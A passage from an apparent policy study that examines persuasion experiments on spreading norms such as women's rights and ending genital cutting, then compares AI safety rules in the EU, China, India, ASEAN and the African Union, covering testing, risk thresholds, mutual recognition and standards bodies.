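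Governments can also compromise on sexuality, for example by no longer imprisoning gay people but still not letting them marry. But this is much harder once each side treats the whole subject as a test of loyalty. The contrast suggests that cultural differences harm a norm most when people reject it to show which side they are on. This is only a plausible interpretation, since there are few norms to compare. The divisions may also fade, as those between states over slavery did.

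The comparison also makes the children's convention look more successful than it should, because it counts states that joined the convention but, for the other norm, states that passed laws. The committee that monitors the convention reads it as forbidding parents to hit their children. Nearly all the world's states have ratified the convention, but only about a third have banned parents from hitting their children.

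## Evidence from experiments on persuasion

In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of an argument by choosing at random who hears it. Cross-national statistics cannot isolate this effect, because countries that have heard the argument usually differ from the rest in other ways too. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 people, reads an argument for outside testing of AI systems to those who get heads, and reads nothing to the others. The two groups should be similar in age, religion and politics, apart from chance differences. If 55% of the first group and 47% of the second then support testing, the argument is the most likely explanation.

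Experiments also help with a problem in studies of negotiation records, where researchers usually concluded that an argument resonated because they saw delegates accept it. An experimenter has to choose the argument beforehand, and can give different versions to different people to find out which part matters.

### Arguments from a local tradition

Masoud, Jamal and Nugent (2016), in *Using the Qur'an to Empower Arab Women*, tested whether Egyptians would more readily accept women as political leaders if the argument for doing so came from the Qur'an. They surveyed about 2,500 adults in November 2013. One group heard a Qur'anic argument for women's leadership, another heard a non-religious argument for it, two heard arguments against it (one Qur'anic, one non-religious), and a fifth heard no argument. Respondents who heard the Qur'anic argument for women's leadership were significantly more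 willing to approve of female leaders than those who heard the non-religious argument for it.

"Significantly" means only that chance would rarely produce such a difference. If the five groups were equal, each had about 500 members, and in groups of that size a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation is enough to be significant. The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. If it is one point on a five-point scale, one person in eight moving up a point would produce that difference. So the effect may have been quite small.

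The same people also answered a question about capping wages, again after a religious argument, a non-religious one or none. *Between Dictates and Dispensations* (Jamal, Masoud and Nugent, 2014), an earlier paper on the survey, found that the religious arguments made no measurable difference to their answers. This counts against the common belief that Islamic rhetoric can persuade Muslims to support any policy. It is also some evidence that respondents were not agreeing with scripture just to be polite, since they could have done the same on wages.

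Jamal and colleagues call the result a "dispensation effect". In their view, the Qur'anic argument mainly gave people who already leaned towards women's leadership, or were open to it, a religious justification for saying so. This would explain why it worked better on less pious respondents, which would be surprising if the effect came only from the authority of scripture. Some of these people may have learned only that they could hold their existing opinion of women and still be good Muslims. A reason still changed their beliefs, but this is a smaller change than giving up a conviction.

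The argument was more local in content than in origin, because scholars at American universities designed the experiment. The survey respondents had also already agreed to listen, whereas Acharya's insider proponents would first have had to get people to listen. A similar approach may work for household decisions. Makino and Umer (2025) gave men in urban Pakistan information about Islamic teachings that support women's work, and report that it improved the men's attitudes towards letting women in their households take jobs.

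A much larger experiment in Sudan dealt with female genital cutting, the removal of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Vogt, Mohmmed Zaid and colleagues (2016) used money from UNICEF to hire a Sudanese playwright and director to make an entertaining film about a family living outside Khartoum. They did not tell Sudanese parents that cutting was wrong. The film's main plot was not about cutting, but three of its four versions added a subplot in which relatives disagree about it. In one version they argue about personal values, in another about a girl's chances of marriage, and in the third about both. WGBH's *What if Gilmore Girls had a female genital mutilation subplot* (2016) describes a scene in which women paint henna on each other's hands and one says she will probably have her daughter cut, because uncut girls have more trouble finding husbands.

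The researchers showed the films to 189 people in five communities, and then to 7,729 people in 122 more. They used an implicit association test rather than asking for opinions. The test measures how quickly people connect cut or uncut girls with good or bad things, which is harder to fake than a spoken answer, and people took it anonymously on computers the team brought. All three films about cutting immediately improved attitudes towards uncut girls. Only the film that covered both values and marriage had a fairly lasting effect, of a week or more according to Anthropologist in the Attic (2016), a blog that quotes the researchers.

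This is some of the best evidence that people can reconsider a deeply rooted practice without first adopting a foreign worldview. The films presented a disagreement that already existed in Sudan and included the arguments of people who defend cutting. However, people watched the films in public and may have been influenced less by the arguments than by seeing that respectable families disagree. Psychologists also dispute how well implicit tests, which measure quick reactions, predict behaviour. The team later studied long-term changes in behaviour, which these tests cannot measure.

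### Moral reframing

Most experiments on fitting an argument to its audience come from the United States. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer study moral reframing, which means defending a position by appealing to a moral value the audience already cares about. American liberals tend to stress harm and fairness, whereas conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. Conservatives were more supportive of same-sex marriage when a message described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Other researchers found that messages appealing to loyalty, authority or purity narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment.

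The evidence has become less encouraging as researchers have tried to repeat earlier experiments. In a well-known 2016 experiment, Wolsko and colleagues presented conservation as a patriotic duty. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports a repeat of that experiment, with the plan registered beforehand so that the analysis could not be chosen after seeing the data. Describing conservation as a return to a better past had also worked well with conservatives, but other teams could not reproduce some of those results.

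There is more research on moral appeals in general, most of which are not tailored to anybody's values. Across more than 400 studies of moral reminders, such as notices asking people to do the right thing, the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the reminder significantly backfired in 12% of them. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis that pools many earlier studies, says the evidence that such appeals change behaviour is mixed.

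Even if moral reframing works well among Americans, it may not work between governments. American liberals and conservatives weigh values differently, but they share a language, a constitution and a lot of history. A message about patriotic Americans appeals to an identity that a foreign promoter does not share. Reframing also has the drawback that Levitt and Merry noticed among women's groups. A conservative who accepts a gay couple's marriage because the couple is patriotic has not accepted that unpatriotic gay couples may marry too.

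### Messages from abroad

Promoters of international norms often cite an authority, such as the UN or a treaty. Anjum, Chilton and Usman (2021), in *United Nations endorsement and support for human rights*, tested in Pakistan whether this helps. They surveyed 614 people in person between December 2014 and January 2015, and told a randomly chosen group that the UN had endorsed a set of reforms to women's rights. This group supported the reforms more, and more of them were willing to help bring the reforms about. But the endorsement had no effect on people who did not already have confidence in the UN.

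That last finding calls for caution. If 200 of the 614 lacked confidence in the UN, and half of these heard about the endorsement, each group would have only 100 people, and the researchers would miss an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation more often than not. The endorsement might have helped slightly with the sceptics, or even hurt, without showing up in the results.

In China, American criticism of women's rights reduced support for improving them. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, surveyed 1,200 people online in February 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said that the government must improve them. A second group read the same words from a spokeswoman for the African Union, and a third read nothing. Compared with reading nothing, reading the American criticism reduced agreement that women's rights in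 China were not good enough by about 6.6 percentage points, and willingness to sign a petition for improvements by about 7.7 points. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

Cope and Crabtree (2020), in *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law*, found a similar reaction in Turkey. In September 2017 interviewers visited 1,335 people across the country and asked them to imagine that the government had decided to turn away any further refugees from Syria. Some respondents also heard that international law obliged Turkey to accept them. The researchers had expected this to weaken support for turning refugees away. It raised support by 0.25 on a five-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation, from an already high level of around 4.0. (Whether the law really did oblige Turkey is open to argument, because it had joined the refugee treaty with a reservation limiting its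 duties to refugees from Europe. The researchers could therefore tell other respondents, without lying, that the law did not oblige Turkey.)

In *Violence, Nonviolence, and the Effects of International Human Rights Law*, Lupu and Wallace (2019) studied when citizens approve of human rights abuses by their own government. In India, Israel and Argentina, people supported repression more if the government's opponents had used violence. According to Cope and Crabtree, Indians who heard that a policy broke international law supported it less, but Israelis who heard this supported it more.

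The Pakistani and Turkish results differ partly because the surveys sampled different kinds of people. The Pakistani respondents came from a university, and 76% of them had graduate degrees. In Turkey the backlash came mainly from less educated people and from supporters of President Erdoğan's party. In Egypt the Qur'anic argument worked better on less educated respondents. Perhaps educated people are more persuaded by foreign authorities and everyone else by local ones, but this is only a guess because the three surveys asked about different subjects.

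None of these messages contained much of an argument. The American spokeswoman did not say what was wrong with women's rights in China, and the Turkish respondents did not hear why the law protects refugees. The experiments show how people respond to being told who disapproves of a policy, but not whether they would have accepted a good reason from the same source.

### When outside pressure backfires

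Someone who distrusts the United States might well ignore American criticism, but it is harder to explain why the criticism would make her more satisfied with women's rights in China. By the rule for revising odds used earlier, it should have this effect only if she thinks Washington is more likely to complain when Chinese women are treated well than when they are treated badly.

Gruffydd-Jones's explanation is that people take some of their self-respect from their nation, so an attack on it makes them look for reasons why it is in the right, and they may convince themselves in the process. The effect was stronger among respondents who had more national pride and among those who distrusted American policy towards China. General dislike of America does not seem to be the cause, since people with a good opinion of the United States were if anything more affected. Many of the 100 people he interviewed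 in public places thought the United States made such comments only to attack China, and some defended China's record on women's rights by pointing to progress over time.

At the end of the survey, respondents who had read the criticism were told that the spokeswoman blamed the government, not the Chinese people. When they answered the question again, the backlash had disappeared. This is weak evidence that critics should single out a government, because everyone who read the criticism also read the clarification, which left no randomly assigned comparison group. Respondents may simply have calmed down before answering again. The original criticism had also already said that the government must improve.

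Gruffydd-Jones concedes that the backlash may be only momentary annoyance, but a similar reaction seems to occur outside experiments. In 2011 President Obama met the Dalai Lama, whom Beijing regards as a separatist. In the five days after the meeting, Chinese people of above-average patriotism were over 11 points more likely to believe that their country was democratic.

The Turkish backlash could have a more practical cause. About 81% of respondents thought refugees had been bad for the economy, and hearing that Turkey must take "all arriving refugees" may have made them expect more refugees. But another group, told that Turkey had promised other countries to accept all arriving refugees, was less supportive of turning them away than the group told about the law. So the idea of a rule imposed from outside probably made some difference. Party loyalty may also have contributed. The imaginary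 decision came from the government, and the president's supporters may have rallied behind it once they heard that it broke foreign rules.

In both countries, people seem to have treated a question about rights as one about their nation's standing. One would expect this from the studies of polarised norms, although those studies were about states. A source that people do not see as a rival avoids the backlash but may not persuade anyone. Many of the Chinese interviewees thought the African Union's concern was genuine, but dismissed it because African countries have their own problems with women's rights.

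Governments can exploit this reaction. Gruffydd-Jones found that the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported foreign pressure over human rights in China at least 228 times between 1979 and 2011. It mostly chose to report pressure from the United States, especially when relations were tense, and hardly ever reported criticism from neutral countries outside the West. So the criticism that reaches Chinese readers is mostly the kind that backfires. American officials who condemn China in public cannot assume that censors will hide the criticism from Chinese citizens, or that it will help if citizens do hear it.

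But propaganda can also spread a norm by accident. In *Call me by your name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025), Chinese respondents read news about racial discrimination in the United States, which the Party publicises for its own purposes. According to PoliSciData's *U.S. Rights Abuses Strengthen Support for Minority Rights in China*, reading it made them more supportive of minority rights. A government that attacks a rival for discriminating implies that discrimination is wrong, and its citizens may apply that principle at home. Risse's argumentative entrapment works similarly, except that here the government's own citizens draw the conclusion.

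### Answers for a foreign audience

Apart from the Sudanese test, these experiments have so far relied on what people tell an interviewer. In *When norms collide*, Cloward argues that people who hear about an international norm can change their attitude, their behaviour or the image they present to others, and can change any of these without the rest. Her evidence comes from Maasai and Samburu communities in rural Kenya, where foreign and local organisations campaign against female genital cutting and the marriage of girls under eighteen.

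In November 2008 her team surveyed 600 people in three areas. Interviewers told a random half of them that American researchers would share the answers with the United Nations, foreign governments and newspapers such as the *New York Times*. They told the other half that a named local organisation would share the answers with the community. The interviewers were local people, and they asked both groups the same questions in the Maa language.

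| Question | Effect of expecting a foreign audience |
|---|---|
| Do you plan to have a daughter cut? | 11 to 19 percentage points fewer said yes |
| Did your most recently married daughter marry before eighteen? | 21 to 35 points fewer said yes |
| Should cutting stop? | No clear difference |
| Should early marriage stop? | No clear difference |
| Were you yourself cut, or married before eighteen? (women only) | No clear difference |

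An interviewer's introduction cannot change the age at which a daughter married, so the second result almost certainly comes from misreporting. The size of the effect is uncertain because few respondents had a married daughter whose age at marriage they could estimate. The respondents who expected a local audience are less likely to be the ones who misreported, because the local organisations were known to oppose both practices, which gave these respondents little reason to exaggerate their loyalty to tradition.

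Respondents apparently misreported their behaviour and plans more than their opinions. Cloward believes that the people most likely to misreport were those who already disliked cutting but had not dared to give it up, and that they did so to look consistent to an audience they admired. Alternatively, both groups may have misstated their opinions equally, since everyone knew that a local organisation opposed to cutting was running the survey, and comparing the groups would not reveal this.

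Foreigners' money mattered as well as their prestige. Some organisations hold "alternative rites of passage", in which girls spend up to a week learning about womanhood. Their families then pledge not to have them cut, and get lunch or sometimes a goat. Cloward reports that many of these girls are quietly cut afterwards. One local director said that even the daughters and sisters of the campaign's leaders were being cut.

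Misreporting was least common in Oldonyiro, a remote area that few activists had visited, where people had less idea of what foreigners wanted to hear. This makes campaigns harder to evaluate, because they teach people the approved answers. If more people give those answers a year later, they may have changed their minds or only learned what the evaluator wants to hear.

Some of the reported progress in Kenya is real, however. The share of Kenyan women who said they had been cut fell by eleven percentage points between 1998 and 2008–09. If the fall came from growing reluctance to admit being cut, the share should also have fallen among women whose ages made them eligible for both surveys, but it hardly moved, from 36% to 34%. Most of the fall came from younger women, who were less likely to have been cut, replacing older women in the survey.

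### From citizens to governments

Public opinion matters to a norm's promoters because governments sometimes respond to it, even in authoritarian states. Gruffydd-Jones cites researchers who credit public anger over wrongful executions with pushing China to restrict the death penalty. But convincing citizens is different from convincing negotiators, who know the subject, have instructions, and hear from all sides for months. A survey respondent usually hears one side for a minute, without a rebuttal. In Egypt, for example, a cleric who disliked the argument for women's leadership could have answered it with other verses.

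Researchers can experiment on people who are closer to diplomacy. *How Activists Perceive the Utility of International Law*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, reports an experiment on 243 experienced staff of non-governmental organisations, which tested whether activists see law as a way to punish offenders or to start a dialogue. Such people know how negotiations work, but most already support the norms in question. An experiment on officials who oppose a norm would be more informative but much harder to arrange.

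Experimenters also decide who sees a message, whereas in ordinary life people choose for themselves. Gruffydd-Jones, in *Who wants to be shamed*, notes that earlier studies of foreign criticism had not asked who seeks it out. Chinese readers who look for foreign news may react differently from those who come across it in a survey. If the readers who look for it are already critical of their government, foreign criticism might encourage them, and the average effect in an experiment would hide this.

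Most of these effects may also be short-lived. In China, Turkey and Egypt, the researchers measured opinions within minutes of the message, and even for the best Sudanese film there is evidence of an effect for only about a week. If an effect of eight points halved every week, half a point would be left after a month. A campaign can repeat its message to prolong the effect, but its opponents can also repeat theirs.

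Finally, people often have reasons not to act on what they believe. In the Kenyan survey, 40% of respondents said cutting should stop, yet 60% of those with uncut daughters planned to have them cut. Some probably said it should stop only to be polite. But a mother can sincerely oppose cutting and still fear that nobody will marry her daughter, as the woman in the Sudanese film does. A better argument about health will not remove that fear. She needs to know that other families will accept an uncut bride, and they may be waiting for the same assurance from her. An AI company's managers could be in a similar position if they believed in outside testing but expected a competitor to release its system while they waited for the results.

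## How countries have written AI safety rules

When managers fear that a competitor will release a system first, they need a rule that binds the competitor too. If the competitor is abroad, its government has to impose a similar rule. The European Union, China, India, ASEAN and the African Union have all published rules or guidance on AI, and comparing them shows which parts of a safety norm governments will write down and which they leave out.

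In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and professional bodies. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. The guidelines differed on what these words meant and what should follow from them. Most came from rich countries, and the researchers searched only in European languages, so the agreement they found was largely among people who already had a lot in common.

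### Six texts compared

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers to evaluate these models, partly through "adversarial testing", which means trying to make a model misbehave. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show compliance in another way. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) summarises the code's systemic risks as severe, EU-wide threats to public health, safety, democracy or the environment. Under the code, developers must divide risk into measurable tiers and say which level they would consider unacceptable. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy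 Large Language Models* (2026), the code calls for tests that target specific risk scenarios and likely uses of the model.

China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that may become technical standards and regulations. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including job losses, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than thirty measures for different stages of a system's life, such as the ability to roll back to an earlier version.

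Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, had published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must never allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code singles out almost the same four areas, but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to the biological ones. The two texts appeared within weeks of each other, so neither is likely to have copied the other. Both probably drew on the same research and company safety policies.

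India's November 2025 guidelines are based on seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint", and propose no new AI law for now. ASEAN published a voluntary guide in 2024 and another on generative AI in 2025. In its July 2024 strategy, the African Union focuses mostly on helping Africa build and benefit from AI, and asks member states to write their own rules.

| Text | Outside testing | Risk thresholds | Incident reporting | Enforcement |
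|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Expected for the riskiest models, with exceptions; the Commission can also run tests | Developers set tiers and an unacceptable level | Serious incidents reported to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Calls for a safety assessment system | Grades risk by a system's intelligence, use and scale | Calls for sharing information about threats | None of its own |
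| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Recommended | Red and yellow lines | Recommends emergency plans | None |
| India's guidelines | Voluntary, with support from a public institute | None yet; an Indian method of assessing risk is planned | A national database of incidents is planned | Existing laws |
| ASEAN's guides | Encouraged | None; companies weigh how likely and how severe a harm is | Encouraged | None |
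| African Union strategy | Left to member states | None | Left to member states | Left to member states |

The texts are much more alike in the risks they name than in the actions they require. Only the EU's rules have firm provisions for outside testing and penalties, which cost developers the most.

However, the table understates what China requires, because China's binding rules are elsewhere. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) explains that the country's 2023 rules on generative AI single out services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they could influence what people think or help them organise. Companies must have such services assessed and registered. A 2024 technical document for these assessments requires at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions to be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable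 content is anything that violates "core socialist values".

China's 2023 rules do not apply to a system that a company uses without offering it to the public in China. In the earlier example, governments C and L disagreed about whether a system kept inside a laboratory counted as a release. China's rules match C's view that it did not. This exemption makes sense in a rule about public opinion, but not in one about losing control of a powerful system.

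American and Chinese texts also overlap on risks. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 documents from the two countries' governments and companies, collected in April 2024. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. They sensibly left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. But they graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak by judgement, and did not measure how often independent readers would give the same grade. President Trump has also since revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which supplied much of the American material, so the overlap may be with the Biden administration's views rather than its successor's.

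### One word, several meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Sheehan and Singer point out that this blurs the line between extreme AI risks and much broader concerns, from hacking to politically sensitive content. The official English title of China's framework uses "safety", but Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), an English article in a Chinese state newspaper, credits the framework with promoting a global consensus on "AI security". The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets "Basic Safety Requirements" for generative AI and classifies them as cybersecurity.

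Chinese researchers sometimes use the word "safety" even more broadly. In *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of "value safety", based on 1,126 incidents involving generative AI. The lowest layer contains harms that they consider unacceptable everywhere, such as encouraging suicide, and the highest contains values that differ between cultures and political systems. Many Western researchers would regard the lowest layer as a safety issue but the highest as a political one.

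The EU's usage is political too, since its code counts threats to democracy among systemic risks. The EU and China both want AI that does not endanger public order, but they want to protect different kinds of order. *EADC* (2026), which builds a test of legal compliance for language models from 13 laws and regulations, contrasts the EU's emphasis on individual rights and procedure with China's emphasis on social responsibility and security.

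The word "safety" has gone out of favour in the United States and Britain. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President Vance as saying that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Both institutes continued to test models, so a government can also stop using the word while continuing much of the work.

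"Human-centred" is even vaguer, because the humans it refers to vary between documents. The AI Act links "human-centric" AI to protecting fundamental rights, which individuals can claim against companies and, in many cases, the state. The law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) quotes the first version of the Chinese framework as taking a "people-centered approach". Here "people" can mean a collective whose interests the state claims to represent. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) calls China's approach "controlled care", because the state protects consumers from companies while also keeping control of ideas. That label is broad for such a large body of rules, but it fits the registration system. An African Union document calls for AI aligned with "the culture and aspirations of the African people", which refers to the people of a whole continent.

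"Control" means different things in different policies. Under Framework 2.0, humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" over AI systems, and developers should build in circuit breakers for extreme situations. The AI Act similarly requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and stop it. An engineer could satisfy both with one switch. But Sheehan and Singer observe that, for the Chinese Communist Party, AI escaping human control also means AI escaping the Party's control. In the African Union's data policy, control instead means that a state should have authority over the data passing through its own networks, so that foreign companies cannot simply take it.

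A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is unsafe under any of these meanings of "safe", but one that explains how to organise an unauthorised march might fail a Chinese test and pass a European one. The common ground is therefore largest where the harm is physical, which fits Keck and Sikkink's observation that norms against bodily harm spread easily across cultures. Countries would agree more easily on a shared safety standard that named pathogens and cyberattacks than on one that only required AI to be "safe".

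### ASEAN's guide and the European model

In 2023 EU officials travelled to Asia to persuade governments to adopt binding rules like those in the AI Act, which was still in draft. That July, Reuters reported that the officials had held talks with at least ten Asian countries and met a lukewarm response. In October it reported that ASEAN was circulating a draft of its own AI guide among companies such as Meta, IBM and Google. The draft was voluntary, had no category of unacceptable risk, and asked companies to consider cultural differences. ASEAN published the guide in February 2024.

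This looks like Acharya's process of localisation, which runs from resistance through local initiative and adaptation to amplification. Southeast Asian governments resisted because they feared that strict rules would hold back a young industry. Singapore was the obvious insider proponent, as it had published its own Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and ASEAN's guide borrows much of that framework's structure. In adapting the European model, ASEAN dropped the bans, fines and compulsory checks but kept the idea that greater risk calls for stricter precautions. The AI Act specifies which uses are high-risk, whereas ASEAN's guide leaves each company to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be and then decide how closely people should supervise the system.

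There is less evidence of amplification. ASEAN has set up a working group on AI governance, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists ASEAN's second guide among the frameworks that now express shared expectations about managing risk. The listing shows some recognition abroad, but it does not show that anyone outside Southeast Asia has adopted an idea from the region.

The dates also make it doubtful that ASEAN localised a European norm. Singapore's framework came two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and its principles resemble those that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. ASEAN may have taken its ideas from Singapore, which had taken part in the same international discussions as the Europeans, and then declined to add a law like Europe's. This would still count as local work by Capie's test, because Southeast Asians did the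 rewriting. But American companies commented on the draft, and they had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary guide.

Another, simpler explanation for the voluntary form is that ASEAN has no regulator that could fine anyone. Its members do, and in December 2025 one of them, Vietnam, passed an AI law that sorts systems by risk and imposes binding duties. The European model may therefore have influenced individual countries more than it influenced the regional guide. Vietnam's law also shows that a voluntary regional text need not stop a member from adopting stricter rules.

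### The case for functional equivalence

Countries that will not adopt the same rule may still be able to achieve the same result. Turobov, Coyle and Harding call this functional equivalence in *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), a report from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. They studied 327 policy documents and press releases, dated 2015 to 2024, from APEC (an economic forum of Pacific countries), ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

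Turobov and colleagues use bias as their main example. APEC recommends trying out rules in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision. ASEAN wants developers to build in safeguards before they deploy a system. The African Union wants to reduce the inequalities that AI could make worse, and the G20 wants training data from a wide range of languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that these different tools achieve the same outcome. They advise Western diplomats to stop asking partners to copy Western laws and to check instead whether the partners' own tools achieve the same result.

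Several of their arguments are strong. A government that helped write a rule has more reason to carry it out. A country without trained staff cannot run complicated safety tests, even if its law requires them, so training people may improve compliance more than threatening penalties. A law that covers only registered companies would miss much of Southeast Asia's economy, where small, mostly informal businesses employ about 117 million people. These arguments apply to governments that share a problem, even if their worldviews differ.

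But the report only shows that four organisations wrote about bias in different ways. It does not measure any outcomes, such as whether bias fell, and cleaner training data and a sandbox could easily have different effects. It also overstates some of the texts. According to the report, ASEAN "mandates" safeguards, but the sentence it quotes begins "Deployers should have" and comes from the voluntary guide.

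The report's evidence is weakest on severe harm. It counts a theme as shared by all four organisations only if each mentions it at least eight times. Ten themes qualify, including gender equality, climate policy and education, but safety does not. "AI risks" is among the fifteen most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20, but not for ASEAN or APEC. The report is therefore a better guide to cooperation on education or farming than on dangerous AI systems.

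### Recognising one another's tests

Governments can put functional equivalence into practice through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. This would save developers money and let each government keep its own reasons for a rule. Singapore and the United States laid some of the groundwork in 2023, when they published a table matching parts of Singapore's AI testing toolkit to parts of the American AI Risk Management Framework. A company that follows one can use the table to see what it has already done towards the other.

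Such a table compares the requirements in two documents. To recognise each other's tests, governments also have to trust the people doing them, which can take a long time. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but did not put this part of the agreement into effect. From 2014, their inspectors observed each other's audits. Recognition did not cover all EU members until 2019, even though the two sides were allies with similar science and decades of experience in regulating medicines.

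Data protection is another warning about relying on equivalence. The EU lets personal data flow to countries whose protection it considers "adequate", which its highest court interprets as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Turobov and colleagues contrast adequacy with equivalence because they mistakenly treat adequacy as a test of whether a foreign law is identical to the EU's. Even under the "essentially equivalent" standard, the court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of what American intelligence agencies could do with Europeans' data. The obstacle was a real difference in protection, which a more generous definition of equivalence would only have hidden.

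Governments also have to agree on what a rule is for before they can decide whether two versions are equivalent. C, which wants to protect customers, might accept a good complaints office instead of testing before release. L, which fears losing control of AI systems, could not, because complaints would come too late. Mutual recognition therefore works best where governments already have the same purpose, at least for the risk in question.

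The most serious objection concerns catastrophic risks, for which a rule may fail if just one country weakens its checks. Suppose ten countries each have one developer about to release a dangerous system, and outside testers catch such a system nine times out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 35% chance that they catch all ten systems. Then one country replaces outside testing with a company statement, which reveals the danger only three times out of ten. The average share of dangerous systems caught falls only from 90% to 84%, but the chance of catching all ten falls from 35% to 12%.

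For a rule about biased hiring software, the average probably matters most, and a drop from 90% to 84% may be acceptable if it brings another country in. But if a single system could help someone start an epidemic, the second figure matters more. Mutual recognition can make this worse, because the other nine countries will have agreed to accept the weak country's statement, which gives developers a reason to move there.

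Turobov and colleagues answer the worry about a race to the bottom by arguing that regional organisations compete to build skills, not to deregulate. Their evidence is again what the organisations say they intend to do. Shipping gives more reason to worry, since many owners register their ships in countries with lax rules. European governments responded in 1982 by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Governments could take a similar approach to AI by accepting foreign tests but repeating a random sample of them.

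The objection applies less to countries that do not develop powerful systems. Most African and Southeast Asian countries mainly need to decide which foreign systems to admit, and they could require a certificate from a tester they trust. But border checks don't work for models that anyone can download and run. Once a dangerous model is online, every country in effect depends on the rules of the country that allowed its release. Framework 2.0 warns that downloadable models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it proposes little more than stronger assessment in response.

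### Disputes over technical standards

Standards bodies often set the details of outside testing, such as what to measure and how. Their standards are voluntary but can have considerable legal force, because members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. An agreed standard could therefore give two governments that distrust each other the common reference point they need.

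Disputes about values continue inside these bodies in technical language. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In 2024 researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded that existing international standards on managing AI risk therefore did not meet the Act's needs. A company can manage every risk to its own objectives and still harm people who are not its customers. European standards bodies had to write their own standards, and missed the original deadline of April 2025.

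Another dispute was about where technical work ends and policy begins. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Their proposals described uses such as police monitoring of public places. Critics objected that such proposals were policy rather than engineering, and that many poorer countries adopt the agency's standards unchanged.

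Rivalry between states can also keep experts away from standards meetings. After the United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, American companies stayed away from some of these meetings because they feared that discussing technology with Huawei's engineers would break the law. The American government made an exception for standards work in 2020 and later widened it. Siddiqui and colleagues list engagement in standards bodies as one point on which the Trump and Biden administrations largely agreed, though Trump's first administration saw these bodies mainly as a place to compete with China.

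Other countries are absent because they cannot afford to come. ISO gives each participating country one vote, but the work takes years of meetings, and someone has to pay the experts. Turobov and colleagues quote an African Union complaint that "most meetings are held in cities in developed countries", where travel costs are high. They also quote an ASEAN speech's claim that only seven of the UN's 193 members belong to the major AI governance initiatives and 118 are missing. The figures come from a UN advisory body that looked at seven initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, 118 had joined none, and the other 68 had joined some.

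Within Europe, the gap is between companies and everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Any committee would want members from companies because they know how the systems work, but companies also pay for the tests and have an interest in keeping them easy.

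One proposed remedy is to move the work to the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred system with fair representation for developing countries. The work was led by a researcher in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also led the earlier paper on cooperation between East Asia and the West. The proposal would answer the African Union's complaint about membership, although membership alone would not supply engineers. It would also suit China, which can count on more support in the General Assembly than in a group of rich democracies. Governments that distrust China will probably see the proposal mainly as self-serving, even if it is also fair.

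### Belief and practice behind the texts

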